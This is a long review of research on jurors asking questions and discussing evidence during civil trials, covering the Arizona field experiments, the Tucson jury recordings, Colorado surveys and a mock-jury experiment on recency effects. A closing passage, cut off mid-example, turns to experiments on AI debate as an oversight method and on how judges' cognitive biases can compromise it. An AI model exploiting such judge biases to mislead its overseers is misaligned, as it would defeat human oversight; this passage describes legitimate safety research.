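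The charge that letting jurors ask questions makes them commit early is a poor prediction of how jurors behave. Most juries asked few questions, and most of the questions were requests for information. Silent jurors also form early leanings, so critics would have to show that jurors who are allowed to ask questions commit earlier than jurors who are not. Nobody has shown this in a real trial, but the field experiments did not test it, so they cannot rule it out.

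Part of the objection to juror questions concerns the burden of proof rather than bias. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove its case, and if it forgets to prove something, the defendant is entitled to benefit. Even a neutral, sensible question from a juror could supply the missing proof. The Arizona study provides no evidence on this point because all fifty of its trials were civil.

Dann and Hans report that in a study of 239 criminal trials in Colorado, 16% of the trial judges and 23% of the lawyers thought jurors' questions had helped the prosecution meet its burden. Nine in ten prosecutors and three in ten defence lawyers favoured allowing questions, although opposition among the defence lawyers had halved once they had tried the procedure. These are opinions, and each side has an interest in the answer, but they suggest that the defence has some reason to worry that questions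 help the prosecution.

Pilot projects in other states had no comparison juries and mostly recorded how people felt. In New Jersey, jurors in 127 civil trials submitted 2,540 questions, with a median of nine per trial. The committee in charge noted that nobody involved had suggested that the process unfairly affected an outcome, but conceded that no study of actual trials could measure this with scientific reliability. In Ohio, over 88% of the participating trial judges approved of juror questions.

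Allowing jurors to submit questions is not routine, despite the approval it has received. In a national survey of 11,752 trials, cited by Diamond and colleagues, jurors could submit questions in 15% of state trials and 11% of federal trials. In 2012 The Jury Expert, a journal on trial practice, listed Arizona, Colorado, Indiana and Wyoming among the states that required trial judges to allow questions in civil cases. Illinois was about to authorise them, while Georgia, Minnesota, Mississippi and Nebraska still banned them.

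Telling jurors only once that they can submit questions may not be enough. In a pilot project in the federal courts of the Seventh Circuit, in the Midwest, judges in seven trials told jurors this at the start and never mentioned it again. None of these juries submitted any questions, and only 38% of their jurors later remembered that they had been allowed to. In twenty other trials, the judge reminded jurors after witnesses had testified. In those trials, 99% of jurors knew they could submit questions, and the juries asked about as many per day as juries in Arizona.

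Diamond and colleagues recommend that trial judges ask jurors for questions after each witness, and that they reword or refuse argumentative ones. They also propose telling jurors at the start of the trial to phrase questions neutrally and to keep an open mind until they have heard all the evidence, the closing arguments and the law. When they published the proposal in 2006, no court had tested it.

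## Arizona's discussion rule: questionnaires and recordings from real juries

Supporters of mid-trial discussion expect jurors to correct one another while the testimony is fresh. If they are right, researchers should find that discussion makes difficult testimony easier to follow and that jurors often drop opinions they voiced early. Critics expect jurors to harden in their views before the defence has called a witness. In that case, jurors who may discuss the evidence should lean towards one side and decide earlier than jurors who may not, and their verdicts should shift, most likely towards plaintiffs, and match the trial judge's own view less often.

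Diamond and colleagues collected many other arguments for and against the rule. Supporters thought jurors would help one another frame questions for witnesses, feel less need to talk to their families, and know each other well enough by the end to choose a good foreperson. They expected these benefits mainly in long trials, because few jurors lose track of a one-day case. Critics thought deliberation would become narrower once jurors knew each other's views. They also raised two objections of principle, which no experiment can settle: neutral jurors should not argue over a case they have only partly heard, and alternate jurors, who may leave before the vote, should not help shape the verdict.

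Diamond and colleagues also found it odd that critics who doubted jurors would keep to limits on discussion seemed to trust them to obey a total ban.

### Questionnaires from 161 trials

The National Center for State Courts ran the first field experiment on the rule. *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial* (Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman, 2000) reports the main results, and the same team published a fuller account for judges and lawyers two years later (Hannaford-Agor et al., 2002). Between June 1997 and January 1998, courts in four Arizona counties randomly assigned their civil jury trials to the new rule or to the traditional ban on discussion. After each trial, the jurors, judge, lawyers and parties filled in questionnaires.

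The researchers obtained usable answers from 161 trials, 85 where jurors were allowed to discuss the case and 76 where they were not. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues' analysis of opinion timing, which used 172 trials, comes from the same project. The larger number probably includes trials where jurors replied but other questionnaires were missing. By chance, the cases under the ban were slightly more complex, and in Pima County the evidence favoured the plaintiff more often in the trials with discussion. The researchers adjusted for both differences.

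In 31% of the juries allowed to discuss the evidence before deliberation, jurors reported no such discussion. Some trials were too short to offer much opportunity, and in others the jurors were rarely all in the room together. Jurors who kept quiet tended to be older, with less education and lower incomes, and felt less comfortable discussing the evidence. Others did not believe the judge when she told them they could talk, and one remembered thinking, "did I hear her right?"

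Including these silent juries makes any effect of discussion look smaller. If talking made ten jurors in a hundred lean toward one side earlier, comparing all juries allowed to discuss the case with all those forbidden to would show a difference of only about seven in a hundred.

Jurors in both groups broke the rules. Under the ban, 14% said they had discussed the case with other jurors and 14% with family or friends. Among jurors allowed to discuss the case, 31% reported talking informally with other jurors and 11% with family or friends. Counting people who did both only once, about a quarter of the first group and over a third of the second admitted breaking a rule. Some of the 31% may have meant only a conversation with one juror missing. Still, permission seems to have made jurors more casual about when they talked to each other and to have done little to stop them talking to family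 or friends.

### When the two groups began to lean

The critics' central prediction failed on the jurors' own account. The two groups began to lean at almost the same stages.

| Stage at which jurors began to lean | Permission to discuss | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | 9.7% | 8.7% |
| Evidence | 41.3% | 43.7% |
| Closing arguments | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Trial judge's final instructions | 7.0% | 6.7% |
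| Mid-trial discussion | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Deliberation | 20.9% | 22.7% |

Each group had more than 600 jurors, so a difference of ten percentage points between them at any stage would probably have shown up, even allowing for similar answers from jurors on the same case. But nearly 6% of the jurors under the ban said they began leaning toward one side during discussions the trial judge had forbidden. Either they had broken the rule or they had confused mid-trial discussion with deliberation, and the second possibility raises doubts about how precisely jurors in either group reported when their leaning began.

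Jurors who were allowed to discuss the case during the trial changed their minds about as often as jurors who were not. The table printed by Hannaford-Agor and colleagues shows only 2.4% and 4.0% of the two groups never changing their minds, but its row labels appear to be off by one row. With the labels corrected, the figures are 39% for jurors allowed to discuss the case and 38% for the others, close to the 38% of criminal jurors in Waters and Hans's survey who never changed their minds.

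Jurors who voted for the defendant began leaning towards one side, and made up their minds, earlier than those who voted for the plaintiff. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues explain this by the burden of proof. A juror who finds the plaintiff's witnesses unconvincing has little reason to wait for the defence's case, while a careful juror who finds them convincing will want to hear it.

Trial judges rated how strongly the evidence favoured each side, and the verdict matched the rating in 82% of trials where jurors were allowed to discuss the case during the trial and 86% of trials where they were not. That gap could easily be chance. The experiment rules out severe harm from discussion but not moderate harm, because the margin of error is about 11 points and discussion might have lowered agreement by as much as 15 points or raised it by as much as 7.

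Hannaford and colleagues found that permission to discuss the case did affect how certain jurors said they were of their preferences when deliberation began. Certainty is closer to early commitment than when a juror first leaned toward one side, but it is ambiguous, because jurors can grow surer of a view by testing it as well as by closing their minds. Arizona requires only three-quarters of a civil jury to agree, and 29% of the juries that had discussed the case during the trial reached a unanimous verdict, compared with 49% of those under the ban. Jurors with permission reported slightly more conflict, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for complexity, close evidence and domineering jurors.

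None of this fits MacCoun's fear that a whole jury would come to share one bias early, because such a jury should have agreed more easily. Discussion might instead have split some juries into firm camps, which would also count as early commitment, but a questionnaire completed after the verdict cannot show whether this happened.

### Fifty juries on camera

Diamond and colleagues recorded fifty civil trials in Tucson with the Arizona Supreme Court's authorisation. They later took jurors' written questions from the same trials. Two cameras and ceiling microphones in each jury room recorded the breaks as well as the deliberations. Over 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but lawyers and parties often refused, and only 22% of the otherwise eligible trials entered the study.

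Lawyers also resisted random assignment, especially in medical malpractice cases, so the researchers gave all four malpractice juries permission to talk. The trial judge in another complex case would not deny its jury permission. To keep the comparison fair, Diamond and colleagues set aside the eight most complex trials, seven of which had permission. That left 42 randomly assigned trials, 30 with permission and 12 under the ban. In two of the 30, jurors had no recorded break in which to talk. Including the seven complex trials with permission, the researchers could observe 35 juries that had both permission and a chance to talk.

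The cameras may have inhibited some jurors, but many spoke bluntly in front of them. Jurors mocked a litigant's weight, for example, and complained that a trial judge seemed to be balancing his chequebook. Juries randomly assigned to be allowed to discuss the case did so in half of the ten-minute periods available to them, compared with 14% for juries assigned to the ban. Eight of the twelve juries under the ban mentioned the case at least once, but mostly in passing, such as wondering whether a chart would be available in deliberation.

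Juries allowed to discuss the case during the trial often ignored the condition that everyone be present. They discussed it in 28% of the periods when somebody was missing for part of the time. A few juries stopped whenever a member went to the bathroom. Others waited for the smokers at first, then lost patience and began without them. In one trial, while one juror was away, another with a good grasp of mechanics explained to seven others how a body moves in a side-on collision and why the engineer's account seemed strange. The absent juror came back just after the explanation ended.

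### Correcting memories and drawing inferences

Supporters wanted jurors to correct each other's mistakes, and Diamond and colleagues checked whether they did. In five long and difficult trials, the researchers found every exchange in which jurors asked one another, or disagreed, about what a witness had said or a document contained, and compared the outcome with the trial record. Jurors arrived at the correct version in 216 of the 244 exchanges. They clearly settled on a wrong version only once, over a minor point. The other 27 exchanges were unclear or went unanswered.

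In one exchange, jurors were sorting out which of a man's injuries came before his accident. Two of them agreed that his back trouble dated from 1995 and his knee trouble from 1997, until another pointed out that the knee was already in the 1995 medical record. The date matters in an injury suit because a defendant does not owe money for a knee that was bad before the accident. Without the correction, the two jurors might have heard a week of medical testimony with the wrong date in mind.

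Jurors spent more effort on what the evidence meant. In the same five trials, 64% of the questions and disagreements concerned inferences from facts that nobody disputed. One such question is whether a nurse who did not write down a symptom had failed to notice it, which no transcript can settle. Other jurors bring experience and common sense, which may expose a weak inference or support it. So the high accuracy on facts shows that jurors correct one another's memories, but predecisional distortion would affect the story they build from those facts.

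There was no matching count for juries under the ban, which might have made the same corrections in deliberation. The main comparison between the groups uses jurors' ratings of how easy the expert evidence was, from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy). Jurors allowed to discuss the case rated it 5.35, and jurors under the ban rated it 4.65. The difference is statistically significant even after adjusting for similarity among jurors on the same jury. The trial judges did not think the experts were easier to follow in the trials where discussion was allowed, so differences between the cases probably do not explain the gap in ratings.

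However, jurors' ratings of how easy an expert was to follow are hard to interpret. A juror may find an expert easy to follow because another juror explained a term, or because the jury has already decided which expert to believe. Ratings of the evidence in general and of the legal instructions did not differ reliably between the groups.

### What jurors said about the verdict

To look for early commitment, Diamond and colleagues counted "verdict statements", meaning explicit remarks on liability or damages made before deliberation. A remark that the defendant "seemed to be driving fast" did not count unless the juror added that the defendant was therefore at fault. A remark about damages had to accept, reject or limit a particular sum, so "a whole lot of money" was too vague, but calling the plaintiff's request "obscene" was enough. They also included what they called technical violations,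 such as asking the other jurors whether they had reached a consensus. Two people coded every discussion independently, and a third settled disagreements.

The standard catches open declarations but misses hints. Judges disagree about where discussing evidence ends and deciding begins. Diamond and colleagues showed 39 appellate judges a juror's remark that a woman had walked to the witness stand without limping. Most thought the remark was proper where jurors may discuss the evidence, but seven thought it would never be proper.

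Jurors made 201 verdict statements in 22 of the 35 juries that were allowed to discuss the case during the trial. The coders counted none in the juries that were forbidden to discuss it.

| Type of statement | Number |
|---|---|
| Defendant not liable | 89 |
| Defendant liable | 34 |
| Both sides at fault | 12 |
| Damages, favouring the defendant | 30 |
| Damages, favouring the plaintiff | 5 |
| Technical violations | 31 |

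Ten juries made 154 of the 201 verdict statements, with at least nine each. On average, jurors made verdict statements in 11% of the periods when they could have talked, but in some short road-accident cases the figure was above 40%.

Here, 119 of the 170 statements that took a position favoured the defendant, although lawyers who fear discussion usually expect it to help the plaintiff, who goes first. Many of the statements came from a handful of juries, so a few weak claims by plaintiffs could account for much of this tilt, but it fits the earlier finding that people who vote for the defendant make up their minds sooner. In one road-accident trial, jurors had heard only from the plaintiff, his doctor and two other witnesses on his side when they began calling the case a "waste of time" and asking whether they could throw it out. After hearing defence testimony, they said more firmly that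 the defendant was not at fault.

Jurors made 79% of all the statements after at least one defence witness had testified. *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* gives the 79% as a share of trials, but most of the statements came after that point in only 14 of the 22 trials, or 64%. In the other eight, most came before it. The late timing is still informative because plaintiffs in the randomly assigned trials called about twice as many witnesses as defendants did. If jurors had announced views at a steady rate, they would probably have made most of these statements during the plaintiff's case.

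Supporters had also hoped that jurors would restrain one another. Jurors did so 31 times, in 12 of the 22 juries, usually gently. One juror admitted to "leaning that way" but was waiting for videotaped testimony that might complicate matters. In another jury, a member kept asking whether anyone would award the plaintiff nothing. The others asked whether this was a preliminary vote, said they were keeping an open mind, and eventually ended the questioning. In other juries, jurors carried on despite being reminded.

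### Did jurors keep the views they had voiced?

A juror's statement about the verdict may express a firm decision or a passing thought. Diamond and colleagues therefore compared what jurors said about liability during the trial with the positions they took later. In 8 of 19 trials, at least one juror who had voiced a view had switched sides by the time they first stated a position in deliberation. By the final vote, jurors had switched sides in 11 of 20 trials, a count that includes a jury whose first vote was anonymous.

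These figures show that some jurors change position after stating a view aloud. But they count trials in which at least one juror changed position, not the number of jurors who did. On juries where anyone made a verdict statement, an average of four jurors did so, and a trial could be counted even if three of those four kept their position. In the other nine trials, nobody changed position.

Continuing to favour the same side does not prove that a juror committed to it early, either. In one case, five jurors made 12 statements for the defendant, and the trial judge also thought the evidence strongly favoured the defendant. Jurors who correctly saw early that a claim was weak would look the same in this analysis as jurors who had stopped listening. Jurors who backed one side early and then heard strong evidence for the other would be more informative, but nobody has analysed them separately.

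In 13 of the 21 trials where liability was disputed and jurors made early statements about it, some jurors spoke for the plaintiff and others for the defendant, so most of these juries at least heard both sides argued in the jury room.

### Where the jury and the trial judge disagreed

Diamond and colleagues compared the verdict each trial judge said he or she would have given with the number of verdict statements, and the result should worry supporters of the discussion rule.

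| Verdict statements made by the jury | Trials | Jury and trial judge disagreed on who should win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 |
| One to six | 11 | 1 |
| Nine or more | 10 | 4 |

They disagreed in 4 of the 10 trials with the most statements but in only 1 of the other 22. If the number of statements were unrelated to disagreement, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in forty such samples. The result is suggestive, but Diamond and colleagues made many comparisons with these fifty trials, and one or two were likely to look striking by chance.

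The four cases help explain the pattern. In two of them, drivers had collided and each may have been partly to blame. The law let jurors divide the fault and award the plaintiff part of the damages, which is what the trial judges would have done. During the trial, however, the jurors assumed that a plaintiff who shared the blame could recover nothing, and one suggested that since both drivers were responsible, "why don't we just send them home?" They learned about dividing fault only from the closing arguments and the final instructions, and both juries found for the defendant.

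Here the jurors could not correct each other, because none of them knew the law. When one juror misremembers testimony, another usually remembers it better. But when all the jurors hold the same wrong idea about the law, discussion gives them more chances to reason from it and to hear others agree. Jurors who had not discussed the case might have made the same assumption and kept it just as long, so the two cases do not prove that talking caused the verdicts. In two other trials where the drivers might share the blame, the lawyers explained the law on shared fault in their opening statements. Those jurors also made several early statements about the verdict, but both juries divided the fault.

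The other two disagreements look more ordinary. In a long injury case, several jurors had earlier spoken for the defendant, but the jury argued vigorously before most jurors concluded that the plaintiff had not proved the claim. In the other case, jurors had made as many statements for one side as for the other and awarded the plaintiff a substantial sum, although the trial judge would have found for the defendant. Both trial judges called the evidence evenly balanced. Juries and judges disagree more often in close cases whatever the rules on discussion, and a close case may give jurors more to argue about during breaks.

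Diamond and colleagues recommend telling jurors at the start that they will be able to divide fault, which would help whether or not they may discuss the case during the trial. They also suggest posting the rules on discussion in the jury room, since trial judges often said only "remember the admonition" before a break. A temporary discussion leader could make sure everyone is present. Courts might also reserve mid-trial discussion for trials longer than a week, where jurors have the most to gain from it.

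### Silence, and what twelve trials can show

The count of 201 to none shows that permission to discuss leads jurors to voice early opinions, but not that discussion creates them. Even if all seven complex trials are among the 22 with verdict statements, at least 15 of the 28 randomly assigned juries with an opportunity to talk made such statements, while none of the 12 under the ban did. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference.

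In the questionnaire experiment, the ban on discussion made little difference to whether jurors began to form opinions. By the end of the evidence, 52% of jurors under the ban said they had begun to lean, compared with 51% of those allowed to discuss the case. That is about four people on a typical jury of eight, whether or not they voiced their leanings. An incident in one of the Tucson trials suggests that jurors under the ban can hold views without expressing them. No member of the jury had expressed a conclusion before the last break, when a bailiff mistakenly said that they could begin to deliberate, although they had not yet received their final instructions. They promptly discussed whether either side had been careless and talked about dividing the medical bills 75 to 25. The researchers reasonably left these remarks out of their count because the jurors believed they had permission.

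When jurors don't discuss the case, they may be undecided, privately leaning one way or firmly decided. The ban on discussion also prevents them from objecting to a hasty view, which makes it harder to take their silence as a good sign.

Verdicts can test the effect of discussion without relying on what jurors say, but the 12 trials without discussion are too few for a useful comparison. Plaintiffs won 64% of the 28 trials with discussion and 67% of the 12 without. The margin of error on that difference is about 32 points, so discussion could have changed the outcome of one trial in four, in favor of either side, without the comparison revealing it. Average awards were $31,912 with discussion and $38,174 without, after Diamond and colleagues left out one award of $2.8 million. Including it would have raised the first average to $185,695, so neither average is strong evidence.

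Chance could also explain several other differences that would matter if they were real. Juries allowed to discuss the evidence during trial took a first vote within ten minutes of starting to deliberate in 39% of trials, compared with 17% for the other juries. They deliberated for 91 minutes on average instead of 117, which might mean they had already sorted out the facts or had already decided. They were also unanimous more often, 79% against 58%, the reverse of what the larger questionnaire experiment found.

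The 161 trials provide better evidence on verdicts and timing, while the recordings better show what jurors do when they are allowed to discuss the case. Neither experiment supports the prediction that discussion leads juries to favor plaintiffs. Neither rules out a moderate effect on how firmly jurors hold their early views, which researchers could look for in the trials where jurors misunderstood the law.

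### What participants think

Trial judges and jurors liked the rule more than lawyers and parties did. In the questionnaire experiment, 73% of the 40 trial judges supported it, as did 77% of the jurors who had discussed the evidence, 51% of the lawyers and 47% of the parties. Most trial judges did not think that discussion encouraged premature judgments, but 55% of the lawyers did, with no visible difference between plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers. Experience mattered more than which side a lawyer represented, and about two-thirds of the lawyers who had tried over a hundred jury cases opposed the rule.

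By contrast, early results from the same experiment, reported by Hans, Hannaford and Munsterman (1999) in *The Arizona Jury Reform Permitting Civil Jury Trial Discussions*, showed that support for discussion rose among people who had experienced it. In Colorado's pilot programme of 53 trials, the share of lawyers who strongly supported the practice similarly rose from 19% before their trial to 32% afterwards. Of the Colorado jurors, 93% said discussion had helped them understand the evidence, and 14% thought it had encouraged jurors to decide too soon.

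These answers are good evidence that jurors value talking to one another but poor evidence about early commitment, because a juror who decided too soon and still thinks the verdict was right has no reason to report a problem. Trial judges and lawyers are also poorly placed to notice early commitment, since they rarely learn what jurors said during a break.

*Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* reports a more recent survey, which asked trial judges and lawyers how the practice works about 25 years on. Of the 31 trial judges who answered, 20 allowed discussion always or most of the time. The other 11 allowed it sometimes or never, although Colorado's rule makes it the normal procedure. Three lawyers seemed not to know that the state allows it. Seventeen of the 27 trial judges who gave an opinion thought discussion improved understanding, as did 36 of 69 lawyers. These figures are a rough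 guide, because only 34 of the state's roughly 200 district judges took part and the lawyers who replied mostly represented plaintiffs.

Some lawyers still worry that discussion during the trial favours the plaintiff, whose evidence comes first. Nine gave this as a reason for objecting, and one said he had not wanted jurors deciding the case "when all they had was plaintiff's evidence". A trial judge who otherwise favours discussion regretted allowing it in a contract dispute. After talking to the jurors, he believed they had formed preferences before hearing all the evidence, despite his repeated warnings.

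Ten lawyers raised the problem of alternates. One described a trial in which the alternate apparently dominated the discussions and helped the others make up their minds early, then left before the vote. In a milder example from the Tucson recordings, the only juror in one trial to voice an early opinion on liability turned out to be the alternate, who was sent home by the trial judge before deliberation began.

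## A mock-jury experiment on mid-trial discussion

The Arizona researchers could decide which juries discussed the case during the trial, but not what evidence those juries heard or in what order. The psychologists Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung controlled all three in a simulated civil trial, which they reported in *Should Jurors Be Allowed to Discuss Trial Evidence Before Deliberation?* (2018). Mid-trial discussion changed the verdicts considerably. Juries that talked halfway through gave more weight to what they heard afterwards, which was not the effect critics had feared.

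### Separating the timing of evidence from the side it helps

According to the law firm Holland & Hart, the case was an age-discrimination suit, and the evidence included some difficult statistics. Some of the mock juries had a brief discussion between the plaintiff's case and the defence's. The others had to wait until deliberations.

Critics of mid-trial discussion usually expect it to help the plaintiff, because jurors have heard mostly the plaintiff's witnesses by then. Kerr and Jung explain why this doesn't follow, in passages reproduced in Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*. If the plaintiff's case is weak, jurors who make up their minds after hearing it will side with the defendant. Likewise, a weak defence helps the plaintiff even though the defendant's own witnesses present it.

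Kerr and Jung therefore varied how strong the evidence was while keeping the two sides evenly matched. In effect, some juries heard two strong cases and others heard two weak ones. Comparing these versions tests the rival theories, because each theory predicts opposite shifts in the two versions.

| | Both cases strong | Both cases weak |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the discussion helps | the plaintiff | the defendant |
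| Evidence after the discussion helps | the defendant | the plaintiff |
| If discussion hardens first impressions | more verdicts for the plaintiff | more verdicts for the defendant |
| If discussion adds weight to later evidence | more verdicts for the defendant | more verdicts for the plaintiff |

The verdicts matched the last row. Among juries that had talked mid-trial, those that heard a very weak defence were much more likely to find for the plaintiff than those that heard a very strong one. Among juries that had not talked, the difference was not statistically significant. A jury that gives equal weight to both halves of an evenly matched trial should decide the two versions in much the same way. The juries that had not talked came closer to this.

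Overall, the share of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries allowed to discuss the case mid-trial and juries that were not. This figure is better read as a measure of how much discussion mattered in these trials than as a forecast of how many more cases defendants would win. Kerr and Jung explicitly reject a simple bias for or against plaintiffs, and extra weight on later evidence would push verdicts in opposite directions in the two versions of the trial.

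### "Already covered"

Kerr and Jung favor an explanation based on the final deliberation, where jurors seemed to treat the evidence they had discussed mid-trial as "already covered" and to concentrate on the rest. Suppose a jury spends its mid-trial break discussing a manager's remark about wanting younger staff, and everyone agrees that it looks bad. When somebody raises the remark in deliberation, the others feel they have dealt with it and return to the employer's performance records. The jury hardly weighs the remark against the records, even though it is as damaging as before.

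Kerr and Jung also considered the related explanation that jurors become more confident in their interpretation of the early evidence once others have agreed with them, and then see no reason to go over it again.

*Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado* reports that discussion had no significant effect on what jurors remembered. If anything, jurors remembered the plaintiff's witnesses slightly better than the defendant's. This makes it less likely that they had forgotten the plaintiff's case, which is the usual explanation for a recency effect. They evidently still remembered the evidence but gave it less weight.

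But jurors' reports of their own attention suggest that something also changed before deliberation. Those who had talked said they paid more attention, though only to the part of the trial after the discussion. Perhaps talking made them listen more closely to the defence's case, and they gave it more weight as a result. Closer listening should also have improved their memory of that case, and it did not. But a memory test can miss small differences in how carefully people listened.

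Discussion may also have left jurors with questions they wanted the defence to answer. A jury that had agreed the manager's remark looked bad would wait to hear the employer's explanation and might decide the case on how good it was. The later evidence always came from the defence, so we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether jurors favoured recent evidence or were judging the defendant's reply.

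Recordings of deliberations could help settle this by showing how much time juries spend on each side's evidence. The Tucson recordings are weak evidence for Kerr and Jung's account. Juries allowed to talk during the trial mentioned fewer of their written questions in deliberation, apparently because they had discussed some of the answers earlier. Colorado trial judges describe something similar as an advantage. One said in an interview that jurors "wrestle" with factual disputes as the evidence comes in and have sorted them out by the time they deliberate. In the Colorado survey, 17 of 27 trial judges and 38 of 58 lawyers thought that discussion helped juries reach a verdict faster. Juries may save some of that time by spending less of it reconsidering the first half of the trial.

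Kerr and Jung found little support for the other benefits and harms attributed to discussion. It had no significant effect on how complex jurors found the evidence as a whole or how well they thought they understood it. Jurors who had not talked said they understood the statistical evidence better than those who had, and Kerr and Jung concluded that discussion had increased confusion. In Tucson, by contrast, jurors allowed to talk found the experts easier to follow. Both results rely on jurors' own reports. A juror who learns that three others read the figures differently may well report understanding them less, and that lower rating may be justified.

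### A bias without early commitment

Jurors who commit early resist later evidence, but in these juries later evidence had more influence than it should. The verdicts are therefore evidence against the worry that jurors who talk after the plaintiff's case will stop listening to the defence. Some jurors may still have stopped listening, because a jury's verdict may not reflect the views of a stubborn minority.

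The effect is still a bias, because a party whose best witness testified before the break lost some of the benefit of that testimony for a reason unrelated to whether the witness was right. Jurors who treat the early evidence as settled may also fail to reconsider it when a later witness casts doubt on it.

Extra weight on later evidence could in principle help by offsetting predecisional distortion. In the invented case of three plaintiff's items followed by three equally strong defence items, the juror who forgot nothing and distorted every item stood at +3.64 when the defence began and finished at 93% for the plaintiff. If the mid-trial discussion led this juror to discount 42% of that lead, and the distortion then continued as before, the juror would finish at exactly 50%, the correct answer. A smaller discount would still leave the plaintiff ahead, and a larger one would put the defendant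 ahead.

In Kerr and Jung's trial, however, there seems to have been little bias for mid-trial discussion to correct. The juries that waited to talk did not reliably favour either half of the evidence, though the experiment could have missed a moderate bias. Discussing the case during the trial added a bias instead.

### How the effect could disappear in real trials

The Arizona field experiments found no sign that discussion favoured either side. Kerr and Jung argue that their result is compatible with that finding, because real trials differ in whom the late evidence helps. The plaintiff's strong evidence often comes early and the defendant's often comes late, but a plaintiff's lawyer may discredit the defendant's main witness in the last week.

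The shifts could cancel out. For example, suppose plaintiffs would win half of 100 closely balanced trials without discussion. Suppose also that the late evidence helps the plaintiff in 50 trials and the defendant in the other 50, and that discussion raises that side's chance of winning by 26 percentage points.

| | Plaintiff wins without discussion | Plaintiff wins with discussion |
|---|---|---|
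| Late evidence helps the plaintiff (50 trials) | 25 | 38 |
| Late evidence helps the defendant (50 trials) | 25 | 12 |
| All 100 trials | 50 | 50 |

Discussion has changed the winner in 26 of the 100 trials, but the changes cancel out, so plaintiffs win exactly as often as before. An experiment could miss the effect even if the changes only partly canceled out. If late evidence helped the defendant in 70 of the 100 trials, plaintiffs would win about 40 instead of 50. The Arizona questionnaire experiment, with 85 trials in one group and 76 in the other, had a margin of error of about 15 points, which is larger than that 10-point drop. The Tucson comparison of 28 trials with 12 had a margin of about 32 points, so it could have missed a 26-point shift even if every changed verdict had favored the same side.

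Agreement with the trial judge is a harder test, because a jury that overweights late evidence may depart from the judge's view whichever side it favours, so shifts in opposite directions need not cancel out. In the questionnaire experiment, verdicts matched the trial judge's rating of the evidence in 86% of trials where discussion was banned. If discussion had reversed 26.5% of verdicts at random, that figure would have fallen by 19 points. But nearly a third of the juries allowed to discuss the case reported no discussion, which reduces the expected fall to about 13 points. The observed fall was 4 points, with a margin of error that included a fall of up to 15.

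The Arizona results are therefore barely consistent with an effect as large as the one in the laboratory. They fit a smaller effect better, as one would expect, since many real trials are not close and a modest change in emphasis would not alter their outcome. Researchers could look for the effect directly by asking trial judges, after each party finished presenting its case, which side the evidence favoured. They could then compare verdicts in trials where the later evidence helped the plaintiff with verdicts in trials where it helped the defendant.

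### One discussion, halfway through

Kerr and Jung tested a single brief discussion, held between the two sides' parts of the trial. They expect the bias to shrink if the last discussion comes nearer the start or the end of the trial. At those extremes, jurors would have heard either none of the evidence or all of it. They also think a shorter discussion would make it harder for jurors to believe they had covered everything.

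Unlike the mock juries, the real juries in Tucson, under Arizona's rule, spread their discussions over many breaks, talking in about half of the periods available to them. If each discussion makes the evidence before it seem covered, then in a week-long trial with talk every day, only the last day's evidence would still seem new when deliberation began. That might give the final witnesses an advantage, but not the defence's whole case. The experiment is most relevant to short trials in which jurors have one good opportunity to talk, between the two sides' cases.

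The evidence was evenly matched, which also gave discussion the most room to change verdicts. Kerr and Jung say the bias might weaken if the defence's case were plainly worse than the plaintiff's and grow if it were plainly better. But when one side's case is much stronger, there are usually fewer verdicts that discussion could change.

They are less worried that nobody's money was at stake. They write that there is practically no evidence that making mock trials more realistic changes their results, whether through more representative jurors, a live trial or real consequences. (Holland & Hart describe the trial as live, but this remark suggests it was not.) Research on note-taking gives some reason for caution. Notes improved memory in most laboratory experiments but not in the Wisconsin trials, although differences in the memory tests may explain that. A longer trial also gives jurors more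 to lose track of, which could strengthen the effect or make them more willing to go back over the early evidence.

### Whether to keep the ban

Kerr and Jung considered two remedies. Trial judges could encourage or require jurors to discuss the case at regular, frequent intervals, which might produce less bias. Kerr and Jung had not tested this, and thought courts would need compelling evidence before imposing such an intrusive timetable. Trial judges could also describe the bias to jurors and warn them not to treat evidence as less important because they have already discussed it. Kerr and Jung doubted this would work, because research on cautionary instructions in general was "not encouraging".

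Until there is better evidence, they regard the traditional ban as the safest option. They do not think jurors' liking for discussion is a good enough reason to lift it. Jurors also dislike not being told about a defendant's criminal record or the likely sentence, but courts withhold this information to keep the verdict unbiased.

The advice is reasonable for trials like the one they simulated, but it goes beyond the evidence when applied to long trials. A ban also has a drawback, since jurors in the Tucson recordings corrected many mistakes about testimony during the trial. Diamond and colleagues suggested allowing discussion only in trials longer than a week. This would keep much of that benefit, and jurors in such trials are the least likely to have just one discussion, halfway through.

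Much of the legal commentary before 2018 had instead favored mid-trial discussion. *Let's Give Them Something to Talk About* (Bregant, 2009), for example, reviewed the arguments in light of social and cognitive psychology and urged more courts to permit it. Nobody appears to have repeated Kerr and Jung's experiment since. Kerr's *Vita* (2024), which lists his publications up to September of that year, includes no later study of juror discussion. *Pre-Deliberation Discussion Makes Sense*, a defense of the practice by the Colorado trial judge Juan Villaseñor and the lawyer Laurel Quinto, does not mention the experiment.

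Villaseñor discussed the finding two years later in *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado*. He still recommends that more states allow discussion, but advises lawyers to plan for a recency effect by choosing carefully what they present last and using rebuttal evidence well. Holland & Hart similarly tell trial lawyers to save something for the end. Nearly all the lawyers who answered Villaseñor's survey had never heard of the finding.

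It surprised the three trial judges he interviewed. One of them had prohibited discussion in four of his five civil jury trials. After learning of an experiment whose authors recommend the ban, he said he would be more willing to let jurors talk.

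## Experiments on people and models judging AI debates

A person who judges an AI debate usually reads all of it in a few minutes. Each speech is about a paragraph long, and the two sides alternate, whereas parties at trial present their whole cases in turn. In most of these experiments, the researchers know the right answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation Bias* that the tendency to favour what one already believes is often studied in research on people working with AI, but rarely in research on overseeing AI. The debate experiments that come closest to studying this tendency record what judges thought before the debate, after it or both, but not during it.

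### Where in a debate a judge could commit

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used a six-turn format in which two language models argued over who was guilty in a short detective story with a known solution. Neither model was allowed to invent facts, and the judge knew the story only from what the debaters chose to tell. In one story, a rich woman leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a party. Fiona Duncan, who took it, wears pointed heels that dent the carpet, while the innocent Colonel Barrow wears a baggy suit with large pockets.

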